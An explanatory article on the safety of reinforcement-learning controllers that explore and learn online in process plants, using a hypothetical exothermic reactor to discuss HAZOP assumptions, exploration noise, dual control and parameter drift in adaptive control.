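# Exploration and online learning by controllers in operating process plants

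## What does a hazard study assume about the controller?

A process plant makes products such as fuels, plastics and medicines by passing raw materials through vessels, pipes and machines. Automatic controllers run the plant from minute to minute by reading temperatures, pressures, flows and levels and moving valves in response. In most plants, an engineer chose the rule each controller follows. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program develops the rule by trying actions, scoring the results, and shifting the rule towards the actions that scored well.

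Unlike an ordinary controller, a controller of this sort may explore once it is running a real plant, taking some actions partly to learn how the plant responds. It may also learn online, which means it keeps updating its rule, or a model behind the rule, from live data. Either can matter for safety because plant owners rely on a hazard study from the design stage, when the study team could examine only the controller described in the design documents.

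### A reactor and its layers of protection

In a hypothetical plant, liquid feed collects in a buffer drum, a tank that evens out differences between the upstream unit's output and the next unit's intake. A pump sends the feed from the drum to a stirred reactor, where it reacts and gives off heat. Cooling water in a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. The reactor normally runs at 85 °C. An alarm sounds at 95 °C, and an automatic trip stops the feed at 105 °C.

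The danger is that a hotter reaction runs faster and so releases heat faster. Heat release rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while the heat removed by the jacket rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the water. Above some temperature, the jacket cannot remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it, and the reaction runs away. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes exothermic reactions as particularly demanding to control for this reason. Its example is a stirrer that loses its blades. The shaft still turns and the water still flows, but heat no longer reaches the jacket properly.

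Engineers surround such a reactor with several layers of control and protection, which teaching notes from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) call defence in depth. The innermost layer consists of basic control loops. Each loop uses a sensor, a controller and usually a valve to hold one measurement at a target, called the setpoint. Most loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes the valve position from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Supervisory control sits above the loops and adjusts their setpoints, often for economic reasons. For example, it might raise the feed rate while electricity is cheap.

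If the temperature still reaches 95 °C, the alarm alerts an operator, who can cut the feed by hand or open the cooling valve further. At 105 °C the safety instrumented system automatically brings the reactor to a safe state. It has its own temperature sensor, logic and feed shut-off valve, all separate from normal control. If pressure builds up despite this shutdown, a relief valve opens mechanically and vents the reactor before the vessel bursts. Any event that requires a protection layer to act is called a demand on that layer.

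In the invented plant, a learned controller has taken over normal control of the reactor. It sets the feed flow and the position of the cooling-water valve. It has no connection to the alarm, the trip or the relief valve.

### State, action, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, the controller reads the state of the plant at each time step, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For the reactor, the state could be the reactor temperature, the drum level and the cooling-water temperature. The action is a feed flow and a valve position. The reward could rise with production and fall as the temperature strays from 85 °C. The policy is the rule that turns the state into an action. It is often a neural network, and training adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called parameters.

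Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set this out for process engineers with a reactor reduced to a small grid of temperatures and concentrations. High coolant flow takes their reactor from medium to low temperature nine times in ten; the tenth time a disturbance leaves it where it was. They call the action a "control" and replace the reward with a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

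minimise E[ φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + … ], with uₜ ~ π(· | xₜ) and xₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | xₜ, uₜ).

Here x is the state, u the action, φ the cost of one step, p the plant's uncertain response and E the average over random outcomes. The policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the same readings can lead to different valve positions. The sum contains only what the engineers wrote into φ. If they reward production but forget to penalise temperatures near 95 °C, nothing in the sum discourages the policy from operating there.

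Engineers can add limits to the problem. Bloor and colleagues include a chance constraint, which requires the policy to respect a limit with at least a stated probability. If the reactor must stay below its 95 °C alarm with a probability of 99% at every one-minute step, a policy could meet that requirement and still spend about 14 minutes of an average day above the alarm. The most common framework for learning under constraints is looser still because it typically enforces them only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

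Discussions of learned controllers often conflate training before use, exploration during use and online learning during use, although the three have different consequences for a plant.

A controller can be trained entirely in a simulator before it is used. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) proposes such a pre-training stage, with no connection between the learning program and the industrial system, because random exploration early in training can produce unsafe or unpredictable actions.

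 A wild move there costs computing time and nothing else. If the engineers fix the parameters at release, the plant receives a frozen policy.

A controller explores during use when it makes some of its experimental moves on the real reactor, with real feed in it. It learns online when the policy's parameters, or those of a model the policy relies on, change while the reactor runs. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage scheme for bioprocesses in which the policy trains at length on an approximate model, then continues training online to adapt to the true plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment at a research factory, leaves online learning to future work and describes it as feasible there only with methods for safe exploration.

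Exploration and online learning can occur separately, so an owner who forbids one has not ruled out the other. For example, a controller with a frozen policy can make small changes to the cooling valve to test the effect, then store the readings for retraining next month. A controller that always takes the action it rates best can still update itself every hour using data from ordinary disturbances.

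### How a HAZOP works

The usual hazard study in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a page of safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, the company had found that the quality of its earlier reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. HAZOP uses a fixed procedure to reduce this dependence.

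The study leader divides the plant into nodes, typically a vessel or a length of pipe. For each node, the team states the design intent, which IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard, defines as the designer's desired or specified range of behaviour. The team then applies guide words to each property of the node. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"; "early", "late", "before" and "after" cover timing and sequence. Combining a guide word with a property gives a deviation, such as "less flow". For every credible deviation, the team identifies causes and consequences, lists the safeguards already in the design and recommends more where these seem inadequate. Primatech, a consultancy that runs such studies, says a team usually has three to eight people and spends two hours on a simple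 node and four to six hours, sometimes more, on a complex one.

A completed row for the invented plant could read as follows.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water line to the reactor jacket |
| Design intent | Supply enough water to hold the reactor at 85 °C |
| Guide word and property | Less + flow |
| Deviation | Less cooling-water flow |
| Cause | Controller fails and drives the cooling-water valve towards closed |
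| Consequence | Temperature rises, reaction runs away, vessel may burst and release its contents |
| Safeguards | Alarm at 95 °C with operator response; trip at 105 °C; relief valve |
| Recommendation | Confirm that the alarm and the controller use different temperature sensors |

Primatech warns that practitioners often mix up these columns. In this row the controller fault is the cause, the shortage of water is the deviation and the runaway is the consequence.

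### A controller that can only fail

In that row, the controller appears only as something that fails. The team had in mind a device with a known purpose and fixed logic, which either does its job or breaks. This assumption comes from the method more than from any one clause. IEC makes the design intent the baseline for the examination and leaves its verification outside the study. It also notes that most documented design intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions. In New South Wales, the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) place the study at the detail design stage and direct it particularly at the operating and safety control systems. A team working at that stage needs a finished description of the control scheme, but a policy that will change itself after start-up doesn't have one.

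Specialist studies examine computers more closely. The chapter *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* in *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice* describes an enhanced HAZOP for computer-controlled plants and a full examination of the computer system, known as CHAZOP. HSE also addresses learning specifically, advising plant operators to regard a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and to assess the risks accordingly.

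The existing worksheet seems to cover a learning controller that moves one valve at a time, because the reactor heats up in the same way whatever closed the water valve, and the alarm, trip and relief valve respond in the same way. It is less clear that the worksheet covers how often the event happens.

For an ordinary control system, HSE does not let designers claim a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. It gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator fails to act correctly on an alarm. If every missed alarm led to a demand on the trip, the scenario in the row above would cause one about every 110 years. Suppose instead that the controller, working exactly as designed, took the reactor past 95 °C once a month. With the same chance of a missed alarm, the trip would face 1.2 demands a year. HSE's low-demand category ends at one a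 year, and above that engineers have to judge a trip by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its probability of failing when needed. The monthly figure is invented, but the example shows how a controller without any fault could invalidate the calculations behind a safeguard.

Combined changes are also harder to capture on the worksheet. The team works through the plant node by node, but the learned controller sets both feed and cooling, so a single decision can raise the feed and reduce the water. Primatech recommends additional "global" nodes to catch scenarios that span several parts of a process. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Pasman and Rogers make the more general point in *HAZOP* that components can all function correctly and still interact in ways that cause an accident.

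Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from unsafe control actions instead of broken parts, which suits a learned controller better. However, *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that while the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components, analysts must reinterpret them for a trained neural network. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) reports a recent trend of similar adaptations to HAZOP and uses autonomous driving as its example.

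### Three ways out of the reviewed behaviour

Reviewed behaviour is the controller behaviour that the team examined or assumed. In the invented reactor example, the controller can depart from it by deliberately probing the process. While the temperature is steady at 85 °C, the controller closes the cooling-water valve slightly to measure how quickly the reactor warms. The team discussed this deviation only as the result of a failure, but here the controller causes it when nothing has failed.

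A policy that has changed since the last shift causes trouble even without any probing. Suppose the controller has learned from overnight data to run more feed whenever the drum is nearly full. It takes only the actions it rates best, but when the operators return in the morning, it no longer behaves as it did when they left. The hazard study gives them little help. Pasman and Rogers report that operators usually have no insight into HAZOP results for their own plant, and that companies tend to repeat the study every five years. A policy updated hourly would go through more than 43,000 versions in that time.

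Finally, the controller may behave in ways the study didn't examine, and this can happen even with a frozen policy. For example, on a hot afternoon the cooling water may arrive warm while the drum is full, a combination that neither the simulator runs nor the team's discussion included. The neural network still outputs a feed flow and a valve position, but nobody has checked whether they are sensible. Exploration makes unexamined behaviour more likely by steering the reactor into unfamiliar states, as does online learning by changing how the controller responds to familiar ones.

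## Why would a controller experiment on a running plant, and what do the experiments do?

One reason for a controller to disturb a plant that already has years of stored measurements is that old data become outdated. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* that historical data often describe a plant that has since changed, because engineers have modified it, equipment has fouled or aged, or production has moved to other conditions.

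The other part is less intuitive. Fresh data can be uninformative too, and good control makes the problem worse by holding the plant still.

### What steady operation hides

Suppose the reactor has a simple controller that opens the cooling-water valve by 2 percentage points for every degree above 85 °C. Let y be the number of degrees above 85 °C and u the extra valve opening. A rough model of the reactor from one five-minute reading to the next is

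yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ − b·uₜ + disturbance,

where a is the share of a temperature error that persists and b is the cooling, in degrees, from one extra point of valve opening. The controller always sets u = 2y, so the model reduces to

yₜ₊₁ = (a − 2b)·yₜ + disturbance.

We can therefore calculate a − 2b from the data, but not a or b separately. A reactor with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 gives 0.5, and so does one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, so a year of readings would fit both equally well. The difference appears only when something other than this controller moves the valve. If someone closes it by 5 points and leaves it there, the first reactor eventually warms by 10 °C, which takes it to the alarm at 95 °C, while the second warms by 1.7 °C.

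Identification is the estimation of a plant model from data. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which concerns electrical loads, gives the general result that identification is not feasible when the setpoint does not change and the feedback gain is constant. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows that parameters an engineer could recover from a plant without feedback may be unrecoverable when a controller is running.

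Feedback can sometimes supply the missing variety itself, if it is complex enough relative to the plant model or if the controller switches between different gains. For PID loops with a constant setpoint, Shardt and Huang report in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* that the data are usable only if the plant's time delay is long enough or the sampling is fast enough. A neural-network policy might in principle supply enough variety because it is nonlinear, but near the setpoint it may act much like a constant gain.

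Even where identification is possible, feedback reduces excitation, the variation in the inputs that makes a plant's response visible. Daniel Rivera describes control action in his lecture slides as "eating away" at this excitation. Records from periods when operators changed setpoints or moved valves by hand are worth checking before anyone experiments. The case for a new experiment is strongest where no such period covers the conditions of interest.

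The formal requirement is persistent excitation. An input is persistently exciting of order n if the long-run average of φₜφₜᵀ is a positive definite matrix, where φₜ = [uₜ₋₁, …, uₜ₋ₙ]ᵀ is the vector of the last n inputs. This means that no fixed weighted sum of n successive inputs stays at zero. A constant input is persistently exciting of order one, a single sine wave of order two, and white noise of every order. Under the usual assumptions, the variance of an estimated parameter is inversely proportional to the number of readings and to the square of the input's amplitude. An engineer who halves the amplitude to disturb the plant less must therefore run the test four times as long for the same accuracy.

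### Actions that steer and inform

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum gave this trade-off a theory, which he called dual control. An action moves the plant, and it also affects how much the controller will know about the plant afterwards. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the tension with a plant that has a single variable and a target of zero:

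xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + b·uₖ + ξₖ.

The controller knows a but has only an estimate of b, with mean m and variance s². The disturbance ξ has variance v. A naive controller treats the estimate as the truth and chooses

u = −a·m·x / (U + m²),

where U is a penalty on large actions. If the estimate is poor, this can overshoot badly. A cautious controller minimises the expected cost of the next step, uncertainty included, and chooses

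u = −a·m·x / (U + s² + m²).

The extra s² makes the action smaller. If s is three times m and U is zero, the cautious action is a tenth of the naive one. That also limits what the controller can learn, because the variance after the action satisfies

1/s²(new) = 1/s² + u²/v.

When a controller makes its adjustments a tenth as large, it gets a hundredth as much information about the plant. In the extreme case, a very uncertain controller barely acts, so it learns almost nothing and stays uncertain. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

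A controller must plan at least two steps ahead to account for the value of information. Klenske and Hennig compute the two-step case by sampling and find that the expected cost is lowest on either side of zero action, so the best first action is a deliberate nudge. Longer horizons quickly become intractable. Wittenmark's *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (1995) describes the optimal solution as straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding, so control researchers have developed many approximations.

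Klenske and Hennig warn that a controller in a single unbroken run has to explore carefully to avoid disaster, because it cannot count on returning to a known state. This applies to any continuous plant, where an overheated reactor cannot simply be reset to 85 °C as it can in a simulator.

### Four ways to explore

Most reinforcement learning programs use a cruder method than dual control. In the formulas below, Q(x, u) is the estimated total future cost of taking action u in state x and acting well from then on.

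The bluntest method is ε-greedy exploration:

uₜ = the action with the lowest Q(xₜ, u), with probability 1 − ε;
uₜ = a random permitted action, with probability ε.

With ε at 1% and one decision a minute, the controller takes about 14 random actions a day. If any valve position is permitted, one or two of those actions will leave the cooling valve less than a tenth open. Bloor and colleagues note that designers can reduce ε as learning progresses. This makes large random moves less frequent but does not limit their size.

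For valves and flows, which vary continuously, designers more often add Gaussian noise to the policy's choice:

uₜ = π(xₜ) + eₜ, with eₜ ~ N(0, σ²).

Small deviations are common and large ones are rare, but any size is possible. Some policies have the noise built in. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess controller whose neural network outputs the parameters of a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws the action. In such a design, σ can depend on the plant's state and change with training, so a noise level that engineers measured at 85 °C may not hold at 92 °C.

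Undirected noise is also an inefficient way to learn. In a numerical example, *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compares it with probing aimed at the parameters that matter for control. The controller that used noise performed slightly better after exploration ended, but its total cost, including exploration, was higher. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) also describes recent targeted methods as outperforming random exploration.

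Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, makes randomness part of the objective. In the cost form used here, it minimises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( φₜ − α·H(π(·|xₜ)) ) ], where H = −E[log π(u|x)].

The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its choices more widely, and α sets the weight on that entropy. α is called the temperature, but it has nothing to do with heat. The optimal policy for this objective picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q(x, u)/α), where Q now includes the entropy term. With α = 1, an action whose Q is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times less likely.

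This policy explores most where the estimated costs of different actions are nearly equal. That is sensible if the actions really are equivalent, but the policy may also often try a dangerous action that the engineers forgot to penalise. Engineers can remove the randomness when they release the policy by always applying the average action.

A controller can also explore without any randomness, through optimism under uncertainty:

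uₜ = the action with the lowest Q(xₜ, u) − β·s(xₜ, u).

Here s is the standard error of the cost estimate and β sets the strength of the optimism. Suppose a familiar valve position has an estimated cost of 10 with a standard error of 0.5, and a rarely used one has an estimated cost of 12 with a standard error of 3. With β = 2 their scores are 9 and 6, so the controller picks the rarely used position, and keeps picking it until the standard error shrinks or the estimate rises enough to bring its score above 9. This controller favors uncertain actions, unlike the cautious controller of the previous section, which makes smaller changes when it is uncertain. On a plant, positions are often rarely used because operators have had good reasons to avoid them.

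### Learning a better policy than the one in use

An exploring controller deliberately acts worse than it could, yet it can still learn what a better policy would achieve. Q-learning does this with the following update after each step:

Q(xₜ, uₜ) ← Q(xₜ, uₜ) + η[ φₜ + γ·minᵤ Q(xₜ₊₁, u) − Q(xₜ, uₜ) ].

The number η sets the size of the correction. Because of the minimum, Q-learning updates its estimate as if the controller will take the best action next, even when it doesn't. Suppose a step costs 2 and leads to a state where the best action has an estimated cost of 10, but the controller takes a random action with an estimated cost of 30. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning moves its estimate towards 12. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the action the controller actually takes next and moves its estimate towards 32.

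Bloor and colleagues call Q-learning "off-policy" because the policy that generates the data can differ from the one whose value the algorithm estimates. With enough exploration and a suitable schedule for η, a table of Q-values converges to the optimal values with probability 1. Off-policy learning can also use data from the old controller or from human operators. If those data are varied enough, they reduce the need for new experiments.

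The drawback is that the estimates leave out the harm future exploration could do. Running at 93 °C may look attractive if the best policy could hold the reactor there without crossing 95 °C, but the controller is still making random moves, which may push the temperature past 95 °C. SARSA's estimates include the effects of such accidents, so it tends to learn a policy with a wider margin, which is less than optimal once exploration stops.

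### How far can the noise move the plant?

A controller might explore by adding Gaussian noise to the cooling-water valve's position every minute, with a standard deviation of 2% of the valve's travel. A Gaussian variable falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.27% of the time, so about 3.9 of the 1,440 draws each day will put the valve more than 6% of its travel away from the position the policy chose. A move of more than 8% will occur about every 11 days. On average, half of these moves will be toward closed and half toward open.

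Engineers can clip the noise, for example at 4%, so that no draw moves the valve further than that from the policy's choice. About 66 draws a day will then land exactly on the limit. The policy's own choice can still jump by any amount unless it has a separate limit.

A bound on each move does not bound the accumulated effect. Suppose the controller adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 m³/h to the feed leaving the buffer drum, while the flow into the drum stays constant and nothing controls the level. Each draw changes the drum's volume by its size multiplied by the time the controller holds it. Independent changes add up as a random walk, so after a time T with each draw held for a time h, the volume has wandered by a standard deviation of

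σ·√(T·h).

Feed noise redrawn every minute moves the volume by about 0.37 m³ over eight hours. If the controller holds each draw for 30 minutes, the volume moves by 2 m³, even though the individual feed changes are no larger, and about one eight-hour shift in 22 ends with the volume more than 4 m³ from where it started.

Holding each move for longer helps a controller because a slow reactor averages out rapid moves. Suppose the reactor behaves like a first-order system with a time constant of 30 minutes, so its temperature covers 63% of its eventual response to a valve change in that time. The table compares the two holding times, and its first two rows give standard deviations.

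| Effect | New draw every minute | Each draw held for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drum volume after eight hours, with feed noise of 1 m³/h | 0.37 m³ | 2 m³ |
| Reactor temperature, as a share of its response to a lasting valve change of the same size | 13% | 68% |
| Daily travel of the cooling valve, with noise of 2% | 32 full strokes | 1 full stroke |

Rapid noise barely shows in the temperature, so the controller learns little from it. The noise alone also moves the valve the equivalent of 32 full strokes a day, in small movements that often reverse direction, which wears the seal around the stem and the mechanism that drives it. Slower noise wears the valve less and produces clearer data, but it disturbs the reactor and the drum more. Whether an amplitude is safe therefore depends on how long the controller holds each value.

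### The tests engineers already run

Process engineers have long experimented on working plants. In a step test, an engineer switches a loop to manual, moves the valve by a known amount, waits for the plant to settle and fits a model to the response. In a test with a pseudo-random binary signal, the engineer switches the input between two fixed levels at irregular times set in advance, which reveals both fast and slow responses.

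Designers of learning controllers could avoid large valve moves by using the binary signal instead of Gaussian noise. A signal that switches between 2% above and 2% below the normal valve position has a standard deviation of 2%, the same as the noise in the example above, but it never goes beyond 2%. The Gaussian noise goes beyond 6% an average of 3.9 times a day. These larger moves don't help in fitting a linear model, because the binary signal is just as informative for that purpose if its switching is equally random.

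These tests are expensive. Himmel and colleagues write that new experiments often require stopping production, that they take a long time on slow processes, and that a malfunction during one can have severe consequences for safety and product quality. *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control* (Kuntz, Downs and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the cost of deploying model predictive control to identifying the plant. Model predictive control uses a plant model to plan several moves ahead, applies the first move and then plans again. Tests with the loop open make it hard to maintain product quality.

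Kuntz and colleagues instead kept the controller running and perturbed its setpoints, on a reactor at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee. The controller continued to enforce its limits, although those on measured outputs were "soft", meaning that it penalised violations without ruling them out. The resulting model cut the controller's average cost by 38% compared with the earlier hand-tuned model, which is good evidence that a planned experiment on a live plant can be worthwhile. For a new plant, which has no such controller, they still recommend traditional step tests or closing the loops with PID controllers first.

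Rivera's slides describe the same arrangement on a refinery debutanizer, a distillation column that removes butane and lighter components. The experiment injects a pseudo-random signal at the setpoint for fuel-gas flow while a controller regulates the temperature at the bottom of the column. Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2007) come closer to automatic exploration. They inject small sine waves into the setpoints of a mill that stays under constrained closed-loop control. They want the system to learn for itself because commissioning time is short and they assume that the mill's operators have limited technical ability.

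### What automatic exploration keeps and loses

A conventional plant test has an agreed plan and fixed limits, the control room knows about it in advance, and someone who can stop it is watching. Of these safeguards, the limits are the easiest to keep when exploration is automatic. Engineers can cap each probe's size, duration and accumulated effect, and they can block probing when the temperature is already above, say, 88 °C.

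Only some methods let engineers plan the experiment in advance. Engineers can generate binary signals or clipped noise beforehand and review the whole sequence before the controller applies it. They cannot do this for an optimistic controller, because its next probe depends on what it learned from the last one. The same is true of an entropy-seeking policy that is still training. In both cases, engineers can review only the range within which the controller may choose.

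Planning matters most when loops affect one another. An engineer testing the reactor would normally change the feed, let the temperature settle and then change the cooling water flow. This is enough to identify both effects if they simply add together. A controller that adds independent noise to both inputs will raise the feed and reduce the cooling water at the same time in a quarter of its draws. With one draw a minute, both will be more than two standard deviations in the dangerous direction about three times every four days. Limits that are safe for each valve alone may not be safe together, so engineers would need to set a joint limit or make the controller probe one input at a time.

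The controller could also announce its probes. The operators' screen could show, for example, that a probe is closing the cooling valve by 2% and will end at 10:40. This works for a few probes a shift, but operators will stop reading the announcements if one appears every minute.

An operator who has no usable notice of an experiment may well conclude that the cooling valve has failed when it closes and the temperature rises for no visible reason. Switching the loop to manual or cutting the feed would then be reasonable, but it would disturb the plant again and spoil the data, since the controller may attribute the effect of the operator's action to its own. After weeks of harmless experiments, operators could also make the more dangerous mistake of taking a real fault for an experiment. For example, they could easily mistake the rising temperature from a broken stirrer for the delayed effect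 of an earlier experiment.

Supervision is the hardest protection to keep. An engineer can watch a test for an afternoon and stop it because the next feed delivery looks unusual or a maintenance crew has arrived near the reactor. Nobody can give that attention to a controller that explores day and night. Engineers can program stopping conditions, but these cover only circumstances that they anticipated and that the plant can measure. Restricting exploration to scheduled periods with an engineer present would restore most of the supervision and also make the controller's experiments much more like the plant tests that engineers already run.

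## How does a controller that keeps learning change between shifts?

A controller that learns online updates its policy using each shift's readings, whether from deliberate probes or ordinary disturbances. Small updates can add up over a shift. If the controller updates once a minute and each update makes its cooling response 0.1% stronger, the response is 62% stronger after eight hours.

### One update, step by step

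Many learning controllers pair the policy with a second neural network, the critic, which estimates Q, the total future cost of an action. Suppose the reactor is at 88 °C at 10:00 and the policy opens the cooling valve to 40%. At 10:05 the program logs a transition, which consists of the 10:00 readings, the valve position, the cost of the step and the new readings.

The program then uses the transition to correct the critic, much as Q-learning corrects its estimates, but with the policy's own next action in place of the best one. The error is

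δ = φₜ + γ·Q(xₜ₊₁, π(xₜ₊₁)) − Q(xₜ, uₜ).

The program adjusts the critic's parameters to bring δ closer to zero. Because δ depends on the critic's own estimate for the next state, a mistake in the critic can spread from one state to another.

Next comes the policy. The program changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate:

θ ← θ − η·∇θ Q(xₜ, πθ(xₜ)).

If the critic rates a valve opening of 42% as better than 40% at 88 °C, the policy shifts towards 42%. The same network parameters determine the valve position at 85 °C, at 94 °C and during start-up, so an update based on one reading can also change the valve position in those conditions.

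Finally, the program starts using the new parameters. It may do this after every step, or it may train a candidate in the background and swap it in once a shift. A batch plant, unlike a continuous one, has a natural pause for the swap between batches. Himmel and colleagues describe training during that pause.

Some controllers update a model instead. Bloor and colleagues cite a predictive controller in which a reinforcement learning program continuously adjusts the model's parameters to follow changes such as catalyst deactivation. The planning software stays the same, but the valve moves it computes change with the parameters.

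### Telling a changed policy from a changed plant

A frozen policy can also perform differently from one month to the next, because the plant changes. Drift caused by either learning or plant changes is hard to see while the reactor is running steadily.

The simple reactor model from the previous section shows why. This example uses the version with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 and the same controller, which opens the valve by 2 points per degree. Warm feed then starts adding 3 °C at every five-minute reading. The table compares the original reactor with one whose fouled jacket provides half as much cooling per point of valve opening, and with one whose policy has drifted to a weaker response. The calm-day column assumes random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C.

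| Case | Valve opening per degree | Typical variation on a calm day | Final temperature with warm feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant and policy | 2 points | 0.23 °C | 91 °C |
| Fouled jacket, frozen policy | 2 points | 0.28 °C | 95 °C |
| Clean jacket, drifted policy | 0.5 points | 0.33 °C | 100 °C |

All three hold the reactor at 85 °C on average. An operator watching the trend display would probably not notice an extra tenth of a degree of variation. But when the warm feed arrives, the drifted policy takes the reactor past its 95 °C alarm in 25 minutes.

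Engineers can tell whether a change in the controller's behavior comes from the policy or the plant by giving the current policy and last month's policy the same list of readings. If the valve positions agree, the policy has not changed over those readings, and engineers should look at the plant. The list has to include readings well away from the 85 °C setpoint, because both versions would pass a test there.

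Cleaning the jacket reverses the fouling, and restoring the old parameters reverses the policy drift. If both have happened, either remedy alone can cause trouble. Suppose the policy has learned to open the valve by 4 points per degree to compensate for the fouling, which brings the final temperature back to 91 °C. Restoring only the old parameters would raise the temperature to 95 °C again. Cleaning only the jacket would leave a controller that cools twice as hard as the one the hazard study team examined.

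### Quiet data and drifting parameters

Engineers have known for decades that a controller can drift because little is happening in the plant. The evidence comes from adaptive control, a branch of control theory in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to autopilots for high-performance aircraft in the 1950s. An early update method, the MIT rule, made some loops unstable. By the end of the 1970s theorists had better rules and had proved them stable, but only under strong assumptions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists three: the designer knows the plant's delay, an upper bound on the order of its model, and whether an input pushes the output up or down.

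Real plants also have unmodelled dynamics, which are behaviours the designer's model leaves out, such as a lag in a valve or sensor. In the reactor model above, the loop is stable as long as the controller opens the valve by less than 9.5 points per degree. If the controller's temperature reading is one five-minute step late, the loop becomes unstable above 5 points per degree. A parameter that drifts up to 7 would therefore look safe in the model but cause growing oscillations in the real reactor.

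Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a lasting disturbance could make the gains in standard algorithms drift. These algorithms change a gain at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by a measured signal, and a disturbance appears in both. If the error contains E·sin(ωt) and the signal contains S·sin(ωt), the product of these terms averages ½·E·S instead of zero, so the gain keeps moving in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

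In one simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the setpoint was constant and a small sine wave disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle, but one gain drifted steadily until the loop went unstable, within ten minutes of simulated time. Filtering out most of the disturbance only delayed the failure. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so with a tenth of the disturbance it would have taken a hundred times as long, or roughly two eight-hour shifts. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only where they could guarantee stable control some other way, for example by switching to a known backup controller.

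In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a simpler explanation. A constant setpoint provides enough excitation to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The two could therefore end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances could move them along it. The reactor data in the previous section left a and b undetermined in the same way. To avoid fitting a model to bad data, Åström recommended monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding perturbations or switching the adaptation off.

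Rohrs and colleagues accepted that low-frequency probing could stabilise the loop, but warned that the loop might then tolerate only extremely small disturbances.

### Bursting after a quiet shift

Parameter drift does not always make a loop permanently unstable. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several well-known algorithms can produce bursts, in which the system's variables swing widely and then settle. The usual explanation is that the parameters drift during quiet operation until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the excitation that was lacking, so the estimates recover, the loop settles and the drift begins again. Anderson recommended input signals with rich frequency content. A reviewer of the paper objected that certain algorithms from a 1981 Soviet textbook do not burst. *Bursting scenaria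 in adaptive algorithms* (1997) partly answers the objection by deriving a lower bound on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimators when excitation is insufficient.

Recursive least squares, a standard way to update a plant model, shows how a quiet shift can prepare a burst. The method keeps an estimate of each parameter and a covariance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. In the basic form that Annaswamy and Fradkov give, P never grows, so the estimator responds less and less to new data. Engineers who need to track a changing plant add a forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, which gives older readings less weight. For a controller that estimates only b, the cooling per minute from one extra point of valve opening u, the update is

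K = P·u / (λ + P·u²)
b ← b − K·(measured temperature − predicted temperature)
P ← P / (λ + P·u²).

With λ = 0.99, one sample a minute and valve movements of about 1 point, the covariance P settles at 0.01. If the valve then stays at its normal position, u is zero and the last line becomes P ← P/0.99. P grows by 1% a minute even though the estimator has learned nothing. After eight hours it has grown by a factor of 0.99⁻⁴⁸⁰, or about 124, to 1.24.

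Warm feed now arrives while the estimate of b is 0.04 °C. The controller opens the valve by 1 point, and the feed makes the next reading 0.2 °C higher than predicted. Before the quiet shift, K would have been 0.01 and the estimate would have fallen only to 0.038 °C. K is now 0.56, so the estimate falls to −0.07 °C. A negative value implies that opening the cooling valve heats the reactor, so a controller relying on this estimate would close the valve as the temperature rose.

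A valve is rarely perfectly still, and small movements slow the growth of P. If the valve keeps moving by about 0.1 points, P grows 56-fold over the shift instead of 124-fold, which is still enough to give one unlucky reading far too much weight.

The problem also occurs with newer estimators. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) gives an example using moving horizon estimation, which fits a model to a recent window of data. One parameter diverges while the data are uninformative, and the error in the estimated state jumps each time an informative input arrives.

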